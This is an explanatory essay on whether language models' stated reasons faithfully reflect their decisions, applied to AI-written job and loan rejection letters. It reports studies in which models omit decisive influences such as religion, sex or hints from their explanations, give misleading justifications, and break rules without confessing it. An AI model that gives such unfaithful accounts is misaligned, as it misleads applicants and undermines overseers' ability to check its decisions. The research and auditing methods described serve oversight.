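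This result is reassuring about complicated reasoning but less so about hiring. A name, an address or a gap between jobs can affect a model's decision without any written steps, so the model's explanation can easily leave out the influences that applicants are most likely to worry about.

Newer models' reasoning is not consistently more faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent internal tests, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

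### Does leaving something out make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because a short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network. They took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced them with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had helped produce those answers even though it omitted the hint.

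They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

This is a fair defence of written reasoning as research evidence. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* similarly suggests treating such reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult tasks, which can be informative without recording every step. But a refusal letter is seriously flawed if it leaves out the factor that decided the case. The applicant gets only one letter, so it doesn't help them that the model might have mentioned the real reason on another attempt.

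Some of the reasons models give are also wrong, not just incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that when researchers asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately, models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument for each.

### Can stated reasons predict what a model will do?

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. One model made a decision about the first case and explained it. Other models then predicted its decision about the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure was:

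> Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, the share of errors that the explanations removed. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained useful information. These explanations were also more useful than those that other models wrote for the same answers.

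That last result suggests that models have some special access to their own workings, but *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence as mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that some apparent successes at explaining internal activity simply follow from how the networks are built, because a model can process its own internal signals directly while another model needs them translated.

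Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment were highly misleading, meaning that every predicting model got the second case wrong after reading one. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

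Models can also suggest changes that would reverse their own decisions, like the counterfactuals a lender might put in a letter. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checked such suggestions by making the changes and running the model again. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point increase in the share of suggestions that worked. An employer can run the same check before sending such advice to an applicant.

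### Training models to give their real reasons

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models by rewarding explanations that mentioned an inserted word or phrase if it had changed the answer and left it out if it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. A different kind of training taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, but that training alone did not get them to mention insertions that had changed their answers.

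In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model by rewarding reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. The second model's score for detecting the influence of planted cues rose by 35 points, but its accuracy on more general changes to the questions rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over from cues in favour of an answer to cues against one. That could be a problem for refusal letters, which are mostly about what counted against someone.

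OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. In stress tests, models broke a rule without reporting it in 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. Such a report could reveal that a model had ignored an employer's instruction to disregard age, but it would not explain why a model rejected an applicant when it had broken no rule.

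Another approach is to let something other than the model make the decision. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into program code, and running the code produces the answer. An employer could have a model read each CV and record the years of relevant experience, then have a fixed rule compare that number with the job's requirement. A letter quoting the rule would faithfully explain the decision. The model might still misread the CV, but the applicant could spot the mistake. This approach does not work for open-ended judgments, such as whether someone's career shows promise.

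### When a model screens applicants

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on language models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions that the models' reasoning did not mention. They changed one detail of an application, such as the name, and ran a model on both versions. If the decisions differed, they checked whether the model's reasoning cited that detail. They reported an unmentioned bias when the differing decisions favoured one version of the detail by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of those cases.

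Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

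In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, typically by three to five points. The models usually did not give gender or race as a reason. They date from 2025, and every job was in software engineering, so the direction and size of these effects may differ for other models and jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that an unmentioned influence is a reason to investigate and does not by itself prove discrimination.

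### What a refusal letter can establish

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applicants for a payroll job and write the letters. One applicant receives this:

> We will not be inviting you to an interview. The job requires four years of payroll experience, and your application shows two.

The applicant can check whether the advertisement asked for four years of experience and whether they have only two. If they have five, they have found a mistake worth contesting. The letter also puts the employer's stated reason on record, which would be awkward for the employer if it interviewed someone else with two years.

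If a language model writes a job applicant's rejection letter and cites lack of experience, the letter does not establish that this caused the rejection. The employer may have started a new conversation, given the model the application and the result, and asked for a polite refusal. The model would then have no record of how the decision was made and could only write a reason that fitted it. The employer could test this by giving the model the same application marked "invite". If the model writes an equally convincing invitation, then a convincing letter is not evidence of how the employer chose.

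Even if a model decides and explains in one go, its explanation may omit something in its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared models' chains of thought with their responses in 10,506 cases where the models had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought mentions it** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
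| **Chain of thought omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An applicant who sees only the final text would miss more than half of these influences. The figures are approximate, because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which a model can use without admitting any influence. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. But the gap is large enough that an employer investigating a complaint should read the chain of thought as well as the letter.

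### Changing one fact and running the case again

To find out whether experience mattered, someone has to change it and rerun the application. Language models usually involve some randomness, so one run of each version is not enough. Suppose an auditor runs each version 100 times with the same model and instructions, and gets these invented results:

| Version of the application | Rejections |
|---|---|
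| As submitted | 84 |
| Four years of payroll experience instead of two | 79 |
| An unrelated job in place of a two-year career break | 31 |
| A different first name | 83 |

The stated reason made little or no difference, since a gap of five rejections could easily be due to chance. The career break mattered a great deal, but the letter did not mention it. The letter could justify the refusal if the employer really requires four years of experience, but it is not a faithful account of what the model did.

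The auditor has to choose the changes carefully. Deleting the career break would leave an unexplained gap, and replacing it with payroll work would change two things at once. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check their alterations for such problems and discarded 42% of the details they had planned to test.

The result for the first name also does not show that the system is unbiased. A model that favours one group by three to five points may treat this applicant the same under either name. Detecting a difference of that size requires testing many applications, which the employer can do far more easily than someone with a single letter.

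### Facts the employer must supply

A language model cannot reliably describe an employer's hiring procedure unless the employer provides the facts. It might write that "our recruitment team carefully reviewed your application" because rejection letters often contain such sentences, even if nobody read the application. The employer should therefore take any statement about human review, and the instructions for challenging the decision, from its own records.

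The employer would also need to tell this applicant which version of the model it used, whether the same run produced the decision and the letter, and whether a recruiter could overrule the result. The most useful document may be the employer's written instructions to the model. If those included an instruction to mark down career breaks, the applicant could learn the real reason from one sentence, without anyone running the application 400 times.
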